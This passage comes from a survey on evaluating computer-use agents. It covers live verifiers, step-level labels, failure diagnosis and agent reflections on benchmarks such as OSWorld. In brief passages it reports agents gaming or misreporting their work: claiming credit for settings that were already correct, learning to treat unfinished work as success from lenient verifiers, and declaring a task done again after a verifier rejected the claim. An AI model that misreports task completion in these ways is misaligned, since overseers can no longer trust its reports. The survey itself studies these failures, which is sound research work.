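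*Agentic Exploration* abstained on 22% of its OSWorld runs, and the table counts these abstentions as failures. The published rates imply that about 42 of its 46 false fails were abstentions, so it seldom rejected a successful run outright. The agent's success rate was 44% according to the scripts. According to the verifier, it would be 39% if the evaluator counted abstentions as failures and 50% if the evaluator excluded them.

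The screenshot judge in that test saw only the final screen, so a judge that saw the whole run might have been more accurate. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of their verifier's 28 false passes on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's scripts. On phone tasks from AndroidWorld, the verifier was right on 90.5% of runs, compared with 78.4% for the screenshot judge.

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that a good checking strategy matters more than a large model. Without training, Judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 all averaged 68% to 70% across the three benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 scored 8 points higher than the small model on the desktop and almost 10 points lower on phones. On OSWorld, the trained small model only matched GPT-5.4 (82.0% against 81.9%), but at a much lower cost.

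Training the small Judge added 8.3 points on OSWorld, 4.0 on MobileWorld and 1.3 on the web tasks. It was trained only on OSWorld runs, so part of the desktop gain may come from learning OSWorld's tasks and what their scripts accept.

Access to the machine doesn't help every model. When Wang, Lu and colleagues ran VAGEN with the small model, VAGEN agreed with the scripts on 65.3% of OSWorld runs, fewer than the best screenshot judge. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 missed many more successes when it could click around the machine without a list of conditions. They suggest that a model that can't find evidence of success may conclude that the agent failed. Their full system writes the conditions first, which removed the problem.

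### Training agents with the verdicts

Developers mostly want live verifiers to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The fairest test of such a verifier is whether an agent trained on its rewards scores higher on a separate measure. Three studies use OSWorld's scripts for this.

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic tasks with VAGEN's verdicts as rewards. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% after training with the next best verifier, an earlier live system called ProRe. The agent improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, so the gain can't come from learning what the verifier would accept.

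The evidence for *Proactive Verification* is weaker. After training on 206 OSWorld tasks with rewards from its verifier, a small agent completed 47.1% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.9%, a gain of nine tasks. Among the 74 tasks held out from training, the number completed at least once rose from 13 to 17, compared with 15 after training with a screenshot judge's rewards.

The Judge also called the Probe to inspect the machine in only about 4% of its decisions during this training, so nearly all the rewards came from reading the recording. The Judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of runs, and its reported false-fail rate was 4.6%, so most of the disagreements must have been runs that the Judge passed and the scripts failed. Some of those may be script errors, but an agent could learn from the rest that unfinished work is good enough.

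Shi and colleagues directly compared a live verifier with scripts. Agents trained on the same OSWorld tasks reached 34.9% with the scripts' rewards and 34.0% with the verifier's. Training on automatically generated tasks, for which no scripts existed, gave 33.5%. These results suggest that live verifiers are good enough to replace scripts for some training. Sun, Yu and colleagues haven't reported a training test of their VeriCUA.

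### What can go wrong

A verifier can change the machine while inspecting it. In the Do Not Disturb example, the verifier had to open the panel containing the switch. A stray click there would have turned the mode on, and a script run afterwards would have passed the agent for a change the verifier made.

There are signs that live verifiers change the machine they inspect. Shi and colleagues replayed the same 321 recorded runs for each judge and then ran the scripts. The scripts passed 171 runs after screenshot judges, which don't touch the machine, but only 152 to 164 after live verifiers, depending on the model. Some of the difference could come from the replays, but only 6 of 327 candidate runs had ended differently when replayed three times. The cause isn't certain, because the drop wasn't largest for the model that clicked the most. The scripts' labels in this test describe the machine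 as the verifier left it, which may differ from how the agent left it.

Cui and colleagues warn that a verifier with a shell could delete files or expose private data, and they recommend running verifiers in isolated environments with limited permissions. *Agentic Exploration* allows only read commands on an allowlist and compares a fingerprint of the stored data before and after each check. *Proactive Verification* relies only on instructing its Probe not to change anything.

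**The machine may no longer exist by the time a verifier inspects it.** An evaluator can save a snapshot when the agent stops. *Agentic Exploration* restores its phone snapshots in about 15 seconds, but Cui and colleagues found desktop snapshots slow to restore and expensive to store. An evaluator can instead replay the agent's actions, but the replay may end differently. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only runs that ended the same way in six replays, so their results exclude unstable runs, which could be harder to judge. A desktop snapshot also cannot restore a real shop's website to its state just after the agent placed an order.

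Some requirements concern events during the run that a final file may not show, such as which program the agent used or whether it asked permission before sending an email. A recording of the run is better evidence for these. A record of the device from before the run also helps. *Agentic Exploration* saves one for phone tasks, so it can count how many new videos the agent made.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for supervising agents, requires visible evidence that the agent made the requested change. Otherwise an agent could claim credit for a setting that was already correct. The design also checks that protected items haven't changed, but only if someone has listed them and they appear on the screen.

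**The verifier and the agent may make the same mistake.** In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its own runs for VAGEN, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same for *Agentic Exploration*. A model that misreads the instruction when doing the task may misread it again when checking, and so accept the wrong result. Shi and colleagues trace most of their verifier's remaining errors to badly chosen conditions, which better access to the machine doesn't correct. For example, the verifier read an instruction too literally or forgot that a change had to be saved.

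There is little evidence that using a different model as the verifier helps. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash in VAGEN lowered VAGEN's agreement with the scripts on Claude's runs from 83.1% to 82.0%. These overall figures don't show whether the two verifiers made errors on the same runs, or whether Claude was more likely to accept its own misreadings.

None of these tests used hour-long tasks. The runs VAGEN checked had at most 50 steps, and only 50 of the 321 runs in *Interactive Reward Agent* had more than 20. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that their verifier recognised fewer successes as the number of essential requirements grew. Longer tasks have more requirements, so this could be a serious problem on OSWorld 2.0, where a task has about 27 checkpoints.

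### Cost compared with writing scripts

VAGEN averaged 17 steps and 12 screenshots per verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs. It wrote about 1,200 tokens, compared with about 800 for a judge that read 14 screenshots at once. With GPT-5.5, the verifier in *Interactive Reward Agent* used a median of 14,900 tokens and a mean of 59,500, compared with about 3,000 when the same model judged two screenshots. Because the mean is so far above the median, a minority of difficult runs probably used most of the tokens.

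*Proactive Verification* used 57% fewer Probe tokens on OSWorld than the same system with GPT-5.4 as the Judge and a few worked examples in its prompt. This excludes the Judge's own tokens, but a small model's tokens are much cheaper than GPT-5.4's.

People write a script once per task, whereas a live verifier uses computing on every run. At the two hours per task that OSWorld's scripts took, writing scripts for the 6,000 tasks in VAGEN's training test would have taken 12,000 hours. Training involved 16 attempts at each task, so the verifier had to judge 96,000 runs, which would take about 1.6 million steps at 17 steps per run. That is a lot of computing, but it is far easier to arrange than 12,000 hours of skilled work. For a benchmark with 108 tasks that many laboratories will run for years, scripts are probably the better choice.

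A model can also write the scripts. *Veritas* (2026) does this for coding and other agent tasks, using the task statement and the starting state of the environment. In the test of *Agentic Exploration*, a model wrote one script per task without first inspecting the applications. Those scripts correctly judged 75.9% of OSWorld runs and 76.9% of ScienceBoard runs. Some of the errors occurred because scripts looked for data in the wrong places.

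*Agentic Exploration* used more than twice as many tokens as the model-written scripts on phone tasks (39,200 against 16,200) and took 97 seconds per run instead of 60. It spent about half of its time writing checks, which it can reuse when another agent attempts the same task. A benchmark's maintainers could review those checks once, correct them and keep them as scripts.

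## Labels on individual steps

Developers need a judgement on each step, not just on the whole run, to find where an agent went wrong or to reward only its good actions in training. Researchers use "step label" for three different judgements, and the same action can do well on one and badly on another.

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet run that illustrates all three. The agent had to add a row of monthly totals and draw a line chart. At step 21 it believed it had selected the chart type "Points and Lines", but the screen showed "Points Only". It continued through the chart wizard, and the finished chart had points with no lines between them.

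One kind of label records whether the agent's action matches what a person did, or would accept, in the same situation. Step 21 is a mismatch. Opening the chart wizard from the toolbar is also a mismatch if the person in the recording used the menu, even though the difference is harmless.

Another kind of label records whether the action made success more likely. Continuing with the wrong chart type made success less likely, but the agent could still have changed the type later.

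A causal label marks the step that made the run fail. Step 21 has this label only because the agent never corrected its mistake. If the agent had changed the chart type at step 30 and finished the task, step 21 would not have the label, even though the action there would have been just as wrong.

### The chance of success before and after an action

*CUARewardBench* labels actions by their contribution to success. Let oᵢ be the state of the machine before action aᵢ, and oᵢ₊₁ the state after it. The action is correct if:

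p(success | oᵢ₊₁, aᵢ) > p(success | oᵢ)

It is incorrect if the probability falls and redundant if the probability stays the same.

A recording shows only one continuation from each state, so to estimate these probabilities an evaluator would have to restore the machine to each state and let the agent continue many times. If the chance of success is near 50%, measuring how much an action changes it to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 runs from the state before the action and 190 from the state after. Labelling every action in a 20-step run would take about 4,000 runs.

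The probability also depends on who continues the task. Opening a terminal may help an agent that writes commands well and hinder one that doesn't. The formula doesn't specify the agent, so annotators have to decide for themselves whom to assume, and they may well imagine a competent person.

Redundant actions are even harder to label, because they must leave the probability of success exactly the same. A pointless scroll slightly lowers it by using up one of a limited number of steps. Opening the wrong menu may raise it, because the agent learns that the option isn't there. *CUARewardBench*, from Tencent, found that redundant actions did much less harm than incorrect ones and were much harder to identify reliably, so it largely left them out.

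*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that call software tools, instead gives a neutral label to exploratory steps that contribute nothing. Language models acting as judges had trouble distinguishing these steps from errors. People find such judgements difficult too. Rosset and colleagues found that people agreed less about how well an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

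### Judging the steps that matter most

*CUARewardBench*, released in October 2025, has success labels for 272 OSWorld runs and correctness labels for 346 of the steps in them. The runs come from seven agents, and each run has fewer than 25 steps. The team left out impossible tasks, tasks that no agent had completed, and tasks that at least eight of the ten agent configurations had completed.

Annotators labelled only key steps, on average little more than one per run. A key good action greatly raises the chance of success, and the agent was unlikely to choose it. A key bad action greatly lowers that chance but looks reasonable. Annotators labelled 182 actions good and 164 bad, so a judge that called every action good would be right 52.6% of the time.

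The team tested each judge model with two prompts. One, adapted from the OpenCUA project, shows the run only up to the step being judged, with screenshots from before and after the action. The other shows the complete run. The table also includes later results from *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*.

| Judge | What it sees | Accuracy | "Good" verdicts that are right | "Bad" verdicts that are right | Bad actions caught |
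|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | run so far | 61.7% | 60.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | whole run | 64.0% | 65.3% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | run so far | 67.9% | 64.0% | 78.5% | 44.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | whole run | 66.9% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 | run so far | 77.7% | 72.7% | 87.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | whole run | 74.9% | 83.7% | 68.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | whole run | 81.2% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 73.2% |

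GLM-4.5V, the best model in the original test, judged 82% of whole runs correctly but only 68% of key steps. All three models with results for both prompts caught more of the bad actions when they saw the whole run, as expected, since a key bad action looks reasonable until its consequences appear. But they also rejected more good actions, so overall accuracy hardly improved.

The prompt that shows the judge only the run so far also uses a slightly different criterion from the labels. It instructs the judge to mark an action as incorrect if the action didn't produce the expected change. But every click in a run can do what the agent intended and still lead away from the goal. In one OSWorld task, for example, the user wanted larger text, and an agent magnified the whole screen.

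This test is weak evidence of how accurate OpenCUA's reflections are, which are a model's comments on recorded steps. The team simplified the original prompt by replacing the agent's reasoning and its summary of the action with earlier screenshots. OpenCUA also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team didn't test.

### Agreement among judges, and evidence from later steps

The Tencent team improved reliability by combining three judgements, two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts and one from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The combined judge gives a verdict only if all three agree. Its "good" verdicts were right 81.7% of the time and its "bad" verdicts 85.1%.

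The published rates imply that the combination of judges gave a verdict on only about 156 of the 346 steps. It called 109 actions good, of which 89 were, and 47 bad, of which 40 were, so it caught about a quarter of the 164 bad actions. A developer collecting training examples can discard the steps without a verdict and record more runs. Someone investigating what went wrong in a particular run can't discard them, and the steps on which judges disagree may well be the ones that matter. The team designed the combination after studying results on these same steps, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

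*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* gets similar accuracy without leaving any steps out. Its starting point is that the screenshot after an action can show whether the action worked, but its purpose may become clear only later. For example, typing a filename is useful only if the agent then saves the file. The method first divides the run into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal, using the agent's own written reasoning. A model then scores each action in the light of the later actions in its group, and scores each group's contribution to the whole task. If a is the action's score and g the group's, both between 0 and 1, the final score is:

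a × [ε + (1 − ε)g]

The constant ε keeps a low group score from reducing the action's credit to zero. An action scores highly only if it was sound and its group also helped. With the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, step accuracy was 67.3% using the OpenCUA-based prompt and 70.8% using the whole-run prompt, so most of the improvement comes from the method. An agent's written reasoning could also cause grouping errors if it misdescribes what the agent is doing.

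### From key steps to every step

Labels on key steps can test whether a judge notices turning points, but they can't be used to estimate what share of an agent's actions are good, because annotators chose which steps to label. The labeled steps are also split almost evenly between good and bad actions, unlike the steps in an ordinary run.

CUAStepBench, which accompanies *SeekJudge*, has a human label for every executed step in 278 runs. About 500 of its 5,634 steps (9%) are errors. If the adaptive-group judge had the same error rates on these steps as on the key steps, it would catch 73.2% of bad actions and wrongly reject 11.5% of good ones. In 1,000 steps with 90 errors, it would flag 66 of the errors and 105 of the 910 good actions, so only 39% of its "bad" verdicts would be right, compared with 85% on the key steps. The true figure could be higher, since routine good actions are probably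 easier to recognise than the surprising ones that annotators selected.

Results on CUAStepBench are poor. The best judge in the *SeekJudge* test found 43% of the errors, and 49% of the steps it flagged were errors, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two figures) of 46%. A judge built on GPT-5-mini found 31% of the errors. These runs are harder than average because the benchmark's makers kept tasks whose outcome their own system could not confidently judge. Even so, the same judges were much better at judging whole runs, with F1 scores of 75% and 69%.

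Accurate labels on every step still wouldn't be enough to rank agents. *AgentProcessBench* found that weaker models can have a higher share of correct steps because they stop early and avoid later errors.

### Matching accepted actions

Comparing an agent's action with a recorded one takes much less work, since the evaluator doesn't need to run any software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNetBench this way in *OPENCUA*, using 100 human demonstrations, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS. At each step, the model receives the task and the recorded situation and proposes an action. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever the model proposed.

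Unlike older recorded datasets, AgentNetBench lists several acceptable actions for each step. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a box around the target, and typed text counts if it is close enough to the reference. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly. The model must also declare the task finished at the right step.

The table compares these step scores with the success rates that Wang and colleagues report for the same models on OSWorld-Verified with a 100-step limit.

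| Model | Steps matched, AgentNetBench | Tasks completed, OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's agent | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |

The table shows that a step score is a poor guide to the share of tasks an agent completes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched two-thirds of the steps but completed one task in twenty. OpenAI's agent matched 6 points more and completed six times as many tasks. The comparison is imperfect because OSWorld runs on Ubuntu and has different tasks.

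The two rankings mostly agree, and Wang and colleagues found a clear correlation between the step score and OSWorld success with a 15-step limit. The exception in the table is OpenCUA-7B, which scored higher than OpenAI's agent on steps but lower on tasks. Both OpenCUA models had trained on other demonstrations from the same collection, so they had learned its style and set of actions. OpenAI's agent was also much better at stopping at the right moment, with 80% correct, compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B and 56% for OpenCUA-32B. Stopping is a small share of all steps, so it has little effect on the average step score.

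### Why 79% per step doesn't mean 1% per task

Assuming that every mismatch is fatal and that mismatches are independent badly underestimates how often agents finish tasks. Under those assumptions, an agent that matched 79.1% of steps would complete about 1.3% of tasks with 18.6 steps (0.791¹⁸·⁶ ≈ 0.013), the average length of demonstrations in the full AgentNet collection. At the benchmark's own average of 17.6 steps, it would complete 1.6%. But OpenCUA-32B completed 34.8% of OSWorld tasks.

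Some actions that don't match the label are still good, because even several accepted answers can't cover every way to do a task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore treats task success measured against recordings as a lower bound, and cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when it could act in the real environment.

An agent on a live machine can also notice a mistake and undo it. *UItron* (2025) gives this as a likely reason why agents do better on live machines than when they are compared against a recording, where a single failed step fails the whole task.

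Mistakes also cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent matched 95% of steps in half of its tasks and about 63% in the rest. It would still average 79.1%, but it would complete about 19% of 18.6-step tasks even if any mismatch made the task fail.

Finally, many OSWorld tasks are shorter. OpenCUA-32B's successful runs averaged 11.6 steps, and 0.791¹¹·⁶ is 6.6%. This calculation overstates the effect of length, because agents are more likely to succeed at shorter tasks.

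The recordings make agents look better than they are, because the model starts each step from a state that a competent person reached and never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. An agent that does well on these familiar screens may be unable to recover from one wrong click. *GUI-Libra* (2026) proves a theorem that relates matching scores to success on a live machine. It points out that matching scores depend on the states in the recordings, whereas live success depends on the states that the agent's own actions produce.

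Recovering from errors probably matters more on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 and completes 13.9% of the tasks when it takes one action per step. If errors were independent and any single error failed the task, it would need to get 99.4% of its steps right to reach that rate. It almost certainly makes more errors than that and corrects many of them.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

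Labeling the step that caused a failure requires a rule for choosing among several mistakes. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies 170 failed runs by agents that mostly used tools, files and the web, and labels the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In one run, an earlier dataset listed a failed web search as the cause, but the agent recovered by opening a file instead and failed later because it made up a file path. Annotators marked 295 failures across 44 of the runs, so the first visible mistake is often a poor guess at the cause.

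Zhang and colleagues did something similar for desktop agents. Their CUAErrorBench contains 204 failed OSWorld runs, 144 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Annotators worked backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only inherited an earlier error. They also recorded the type of error, the evidence, and what the agent should have done.

More than half of the failures (110) came from reasoning and control, such as a bad plan or stopping too early. Another 36 came from misreading the screen and 25 from acting on the wrong target or in the wrong way. In 20 runs the task was impossible and the agent didn't realise it. Annotators blamed another 10 on the benchmark, for example because the task or its check was faulty.

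Two annotators labelled each run separately before discussing it. They chose the same step in 85.8% of runs and the same broad category in 94.6%. That agreement is high for runs of up to 50 steps, but both annotators could see a diagnosis proposed by the automatic debugger, which may have steered them towards the same answer. If those proposals were about as accurate as the debugger was in later tests, the annotators can't simply have copied them.

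The debugger is a language model that is told that the run failed and inspects steps one at a time, with screenshots from before and after each action. On the 144 Claude runs, it found the exact step 25% to 29% of the time, depending on the model used. At best, it came within two steps of the human label 48% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got both the step and the detailed error type right in 19.4% of runs, compared with 11.1% when the same model read the run in one pass.

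### Whether the corrections worked

A diagnosis can be useful even if it names the wrong step. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave diagnoses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it try the 144 failed tasks again. In one test, the agent continued from the end of its failed 50-step run, and in the other it restarted just before the root cause. The table shows how many tasks it then completed.

| What the agent received | Continued from step 51 | Restarted before the root cause |
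|---|---:|---:|
| Record of its earlier actions | 18 | 20 |
| The same, plus a request to diagnose itself | 20 | 22 |
| Debugger's diagnosis | 31 | 41 |
| Debugger's diagnosis plus lessons from other runs | 37 | 43 |
| Human diagnosis | 42 | 46 |

The debugger's diagnoses roughly doubled the number of recovered tasks and helped nearly as much as human diagnoses. This is surprising because the debugger usually names the wrong step. A diagnosis that is off by a few steps may still describe the right problem, but part of the gain probably has other sources.

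The agents that received a diagnosis also got help from software, which added a description of the screen, the positions of relevant text and a suggested place to click after each action. The diagnoses also revealed some answers. The agent had failed to recognise that 19 of the 144 tasks were impossible. OSWorld gives full credit for ending such a task with FAIL, so an agent told that the task is infeasible knows exactly what to do. When the agent continued from step 51, the human diagnoses recovered 24 more tasks than the bare record, and up to 19 of those could be impossible tasks.

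Correcting the original mistake was often not enough to complete the task. When given human diagnoses, the agent continuing from step 51 corrected the root error in 67 runs but completed only 42 tasks, so at least 25 of the 67 runs still failed. The root cause was the first serious obstacle in those runs but not the only one. Tasks of several hundred steps could have many more obstacles, which would make a single causal label less useful.

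Labeling steps also takes time. Barke and colleagues spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or 62.5 hours in total, even though most runs had well under 50 steps.

### Milestones

A milestone label marks a step that completes a meaningful part of the task, such as saving the edited document. A milestone is an event during the run, unlike a checkpoint.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* uses milestones to save money. A small model handles most of the task, and a larger one checks the screen whenever a detector reports a milestone. A language model labelled the detector's training data using the agent's written reasoning and actions, without screenshots.

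The detector matched these labels on 94.1% of steps, but mostly because few steps are milestones. It found 65% of the milestones, and 59% of the steps it flagged were milestones, for an F1 of 62%. Separate labelling runs by GPT-5.2 agreed with each other at an F1 of only 77%, so the labels are uncertain too. This comparison used no human labels.

Milestones taken from a reference solution can also fail to credit real progress because, as *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* points out, an agent that takes another valid route may never pass them.

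The larger model's checks are meant to catch errors that aren't obvious from nearby steps. For example, an agent may open the wrong customer's record and then fill in every field neatly, so each of those steps looks fine next to the ones around it. A false milestone does little harm in this system because it only triggers an unnecessary check, but in a benchmark score it would count as progress.

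## Written reflections as evidence of competence

A reflection, unlike a step label, is text in which an agent comments on whether its earlier steps worked and what to do next. For example, an agent may write that its last click opened the wrong menu and that it should go back. Such text makes an agent look aware of what it is doing, and it is useful to developers. But some agents write about their mistakes without fixing them, while others correct errors and never mention them.

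### Text written during a run

Wang and colleagues describe an OSWorld run in which one of their OpenCUA agents had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. At step 4 the agent was on Chrome's extensions page and wrote that this was "exactly where I need to be". It then followed a link to the Chrome Web Store and clicked "Sign In", reasoning that installing an extension often requires an account. At step 6, on Google's sign-in page, it wrote that it might not need to sign in after all, and clicked the back button. By step 10 it had returned to the extensions page and described it in the same words. This time it switched on developer mode, which revealed a button for loading local extensions.

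The agent wrote the reflection at step 6 before it knew whether going back would help, so the text could influence its choice. The agent then changed course, which makes this reflection some evidence of competence. The sentence about being in the right place is much weaker evidence, because the agent wrote it once before a wrong turn and once before the right action.

In OpenCUA's default setup, the model receives a record of its earlier actions but not its earlier thoughts. Wang and colleagues found that including the thoughts didn't help and may have introduced false information. A reflection can therefore shape the action written immediately after it, but the agent doesn't read it again.

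### How OpenCUA adds reflections to human recordings

Developers also add reflections to finished runs. OpenCUA's training data comes from recordings of people doing tasks on their own computers. The recordings contain clicks and keystrokes but no reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 27,000 recordings without adding reasoning, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for every step, using it in three roles.

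The model, acting as the reflector, compares the screenshots from before and after an action and reads the action's code. If the action was wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why. If it was right, the reflector describes what changed on the screen.

As the generator, the model writes the reasoning that should lead to the recorded action. It receives the task, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the recorded action. For mouse actions, it also gets a red marker where the person clicked and an enlarged image of the surrounding area. The reflector then checks whether the reasoning fits the screenshot and the code.

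As the summarizer, the model rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each recording for difficulty, efficiency and how well it matches the task. All this text cost about 60 cents per recording.

Wang and colleagues don't use steps marked as wrong or redundant as training targets, so the agent doesn't learn to copy them, but it can still learn from the steps that follow. If a person opens the wrong menu at step 7 and closes it at step 8, the agent trains on step 8, including the text about having opened the wrong menu by mistake, but not on step 7. Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless recordings, which contain no examples of someone correcting a mistake.

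### Whether the added text improves task success

To test the effect of the written reasoning, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on about 17,000 recordings. The version trained on short reasoning in the style of an earlier project completed 11.5% of OSWorld tasks, while the version trained on the longer, reflective reasoning completed 15.3%.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the second version had become better at correcting itself. But the longer text also contains more planning and more memory of earlier steps, and the test doesn't separate their effects from that of reflection. The difference is about 14 tasks, and its margin of error is about 5 points if the two results are independent, so chance could explain some or all of it.

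They also found that a similar model, after training, completed 18.5% of tasks when it wrote its thoughts before each action and 16.9% when it wrote only the action. The agent could therefore do most of what it was capable of without writing any reflections.

Bu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reflections, because they kept the amount of training data fixed at 100,000 steps. A model trained on steps from OpenCUA's human recordings, without reflections, completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks. Replacing a tenth of those steps with reflective steps raised this to 16.1% when the reflective steps came from the same human recordings, and to 18.8% when they came from agents' runs.

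The likely reason is that people and agents make different mistakes. Bu and colleagues compared about 1,500 runs by 12 agents with three common training sets, including OpenCUA's. The training sets mostly contained mistakes that are visible immediately, such as a click that does nothing. The agents more often made mistakes in planning or judging progress, some of which became visible only several steps later. A reflector that looks at the screen just before and just after one action is poorly suited to catching such mistakes.

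More reflection isn't always better, either. Bu and colleagues got their highest success rate, 21.4%, when all the steps came from agents' runs and 10% of them were reflective. With 30% reflective steps, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. Even their finished agents sometimes reconsidered too much and ran out of steps.

Model-written judgements are also useful for filtering data. Bu and colleagues used them to discard wrong steps from successful runs and keep good steps from failed ones. The judging models agreed with people about 90% of the time, which is probably good enough for choosing training examples, since a developer can tolerate some bad ones.

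### What an added reflection doesn't prove

The reflector judges an action after seeing its result. The person had not seen the result when they clicked, and an agent in the same position wouldn't have either. Suppose a dialog offers two folders with similar names and the person opens the wrong one. The next screenshot shows unfamiliar files, and the reflector writes that the other folder was the right choice. The reflector only had to look at the outcome to write this, even though it reads like good judgement.

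The generator has an even bigger advantage, because it knows which action to justify. Wang and colleagues keep such hints out of the screenshots the agent learns from. For each click, they use an image from before the pointer started moving, because a pointer already on the right button would reveal the answer. The red marker gives the generator that same hint. This is a sensible way to produce training text, but a convincing explanation of a click is no evidence that the model would have chosen that click on its own.

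Someone other than the agent may also have performed the run. More than 600 people contributed to OpenCUA's recordings, for example. When one of them notices that they have opened the wrong menu and closes it, the recording is evidence that this person can recover from a mistake. An agent trained on the recording may learn to do the same, but only testing the agent can establish whether it has.

Another problem is that the same model fills every role. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistakes a disabled button for an active one when it writes the reasoning, it may repeat the mistake when it checks that reasoning, leaving text that is consistent but wrong. Human labels would expose such errors, and the results for key steps on *CUARewardBench* suggest that these errors could be common.

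### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Bu and colleagues measure noticing and recovery separately in GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 test cases built from failed OSWorld runs. Experts found the step that caused each failure, corrected any unrelated mistakes before it, and assigned the failure to one of 11 error types. The benchmark restores the machine and replays the run up to the mistake and for zero, one, three or five steps beyond it, a number called the depth of the error. The agent being tested then receives the history so far and has to finish the task.

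A vision-language model judges whether the agent recognised the mistake, based on what the agent writes when it takes over. Recovery means the agent then completed the task. The table gives the results for six of the agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Noticed the mistake | Recovered, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
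| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |

In the second row, GPT-5.1 chooses each action and Jedi-7B, a small specialised model, locates where on the screen to perform it. This pair detected 34.6% of the mistakes and recovered in 55.8% of cases at depth 0. OpenCUA-32B detected more mistakes (50.3%) but recovered in fewer cases (45.5%). Ranking the two by their written reflections would therefore reverse their order on recovery.

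GPT-5.1 detected about as many mistakes alone as it did with Jedi-7B, but recovered less than half as often. Since GPT-5.1 detected the mistakes in both setups, the difference probably comes from how accurately each setup could carry out its plans.

Bu and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery, at least for awareness the agent puts in writing when it takes over. GUI-Owl-7B mentioned only 5.9% of the mistakes, yet its recovery rate averaged 15.7% over the four depths. If each depth has the same number of cases, the agent recovered without first mentioning the mistake in at least 9.8% of cases. It may have noticed the mistake later, or it may just write very little. OpenCUA-32B had the opposite problem. Its recovery rate averaged 34.3%, and by the same reasoning it recognised the mistake but still failed to recover in at least 16%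 of cases.

Recovery also gets less likely as a mistake gets older. Between depth 0 and depth 5, the recovery rate fell by 48% for Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 and by 43% for OpenCUA-32B. Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because the machine's state moves further from the goal and the steps taken since the mistake mislead the agent. Five steps is short compared with the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the agent submitted the form almost 500 steps after reading the policy.

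Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in one place as the moment just after the mistake and in another as a run containing only correct steps, so its meaning isn't entirely clear. If the second description is right, the depth 0 column measures how often an agent finishes a task that is going well, and the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 is the effect of the mistake, about 12 points for Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 and 8 points for OpenCUA-32B. Under either description, Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 recovers more often than OpenCUA-32B at every depth.

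The benchmark has other limits. Its cases come only from runs that failed, so it leaves out mistakes that the original agents corrected easily. The tested agents inherit mistakes that other agents may have made, in a history that Bu and colleagues had to convert to each agent's format. An agent that doubted every step would also get a perfect awareness rate, so the benchmark should report a false-alarm rate too. The same team trained RoTS-32B specifically to recover from such mistakes, so its good results here are less surprising than its consistency over repeated runs of ordinary OSWorld tasks.

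### Feedback that doesn't change the next action

An agent may repeat a mistake even after reading an accurate description of it. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured this for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model small enough to run locally. When the agent seemed stuck in a loop on an OSWorld task, the harness had it write a reflection on how to recover. The agent then repeated the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of these runs failed. In one run, the agent had tried several times to turn on a switch, and the reflection merely repeated the instruction to turn it on.

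Similarly, when a verifier rejected the agent's claim to have completed the task and explained why, the agent again declared the task done 73.4% of the time.

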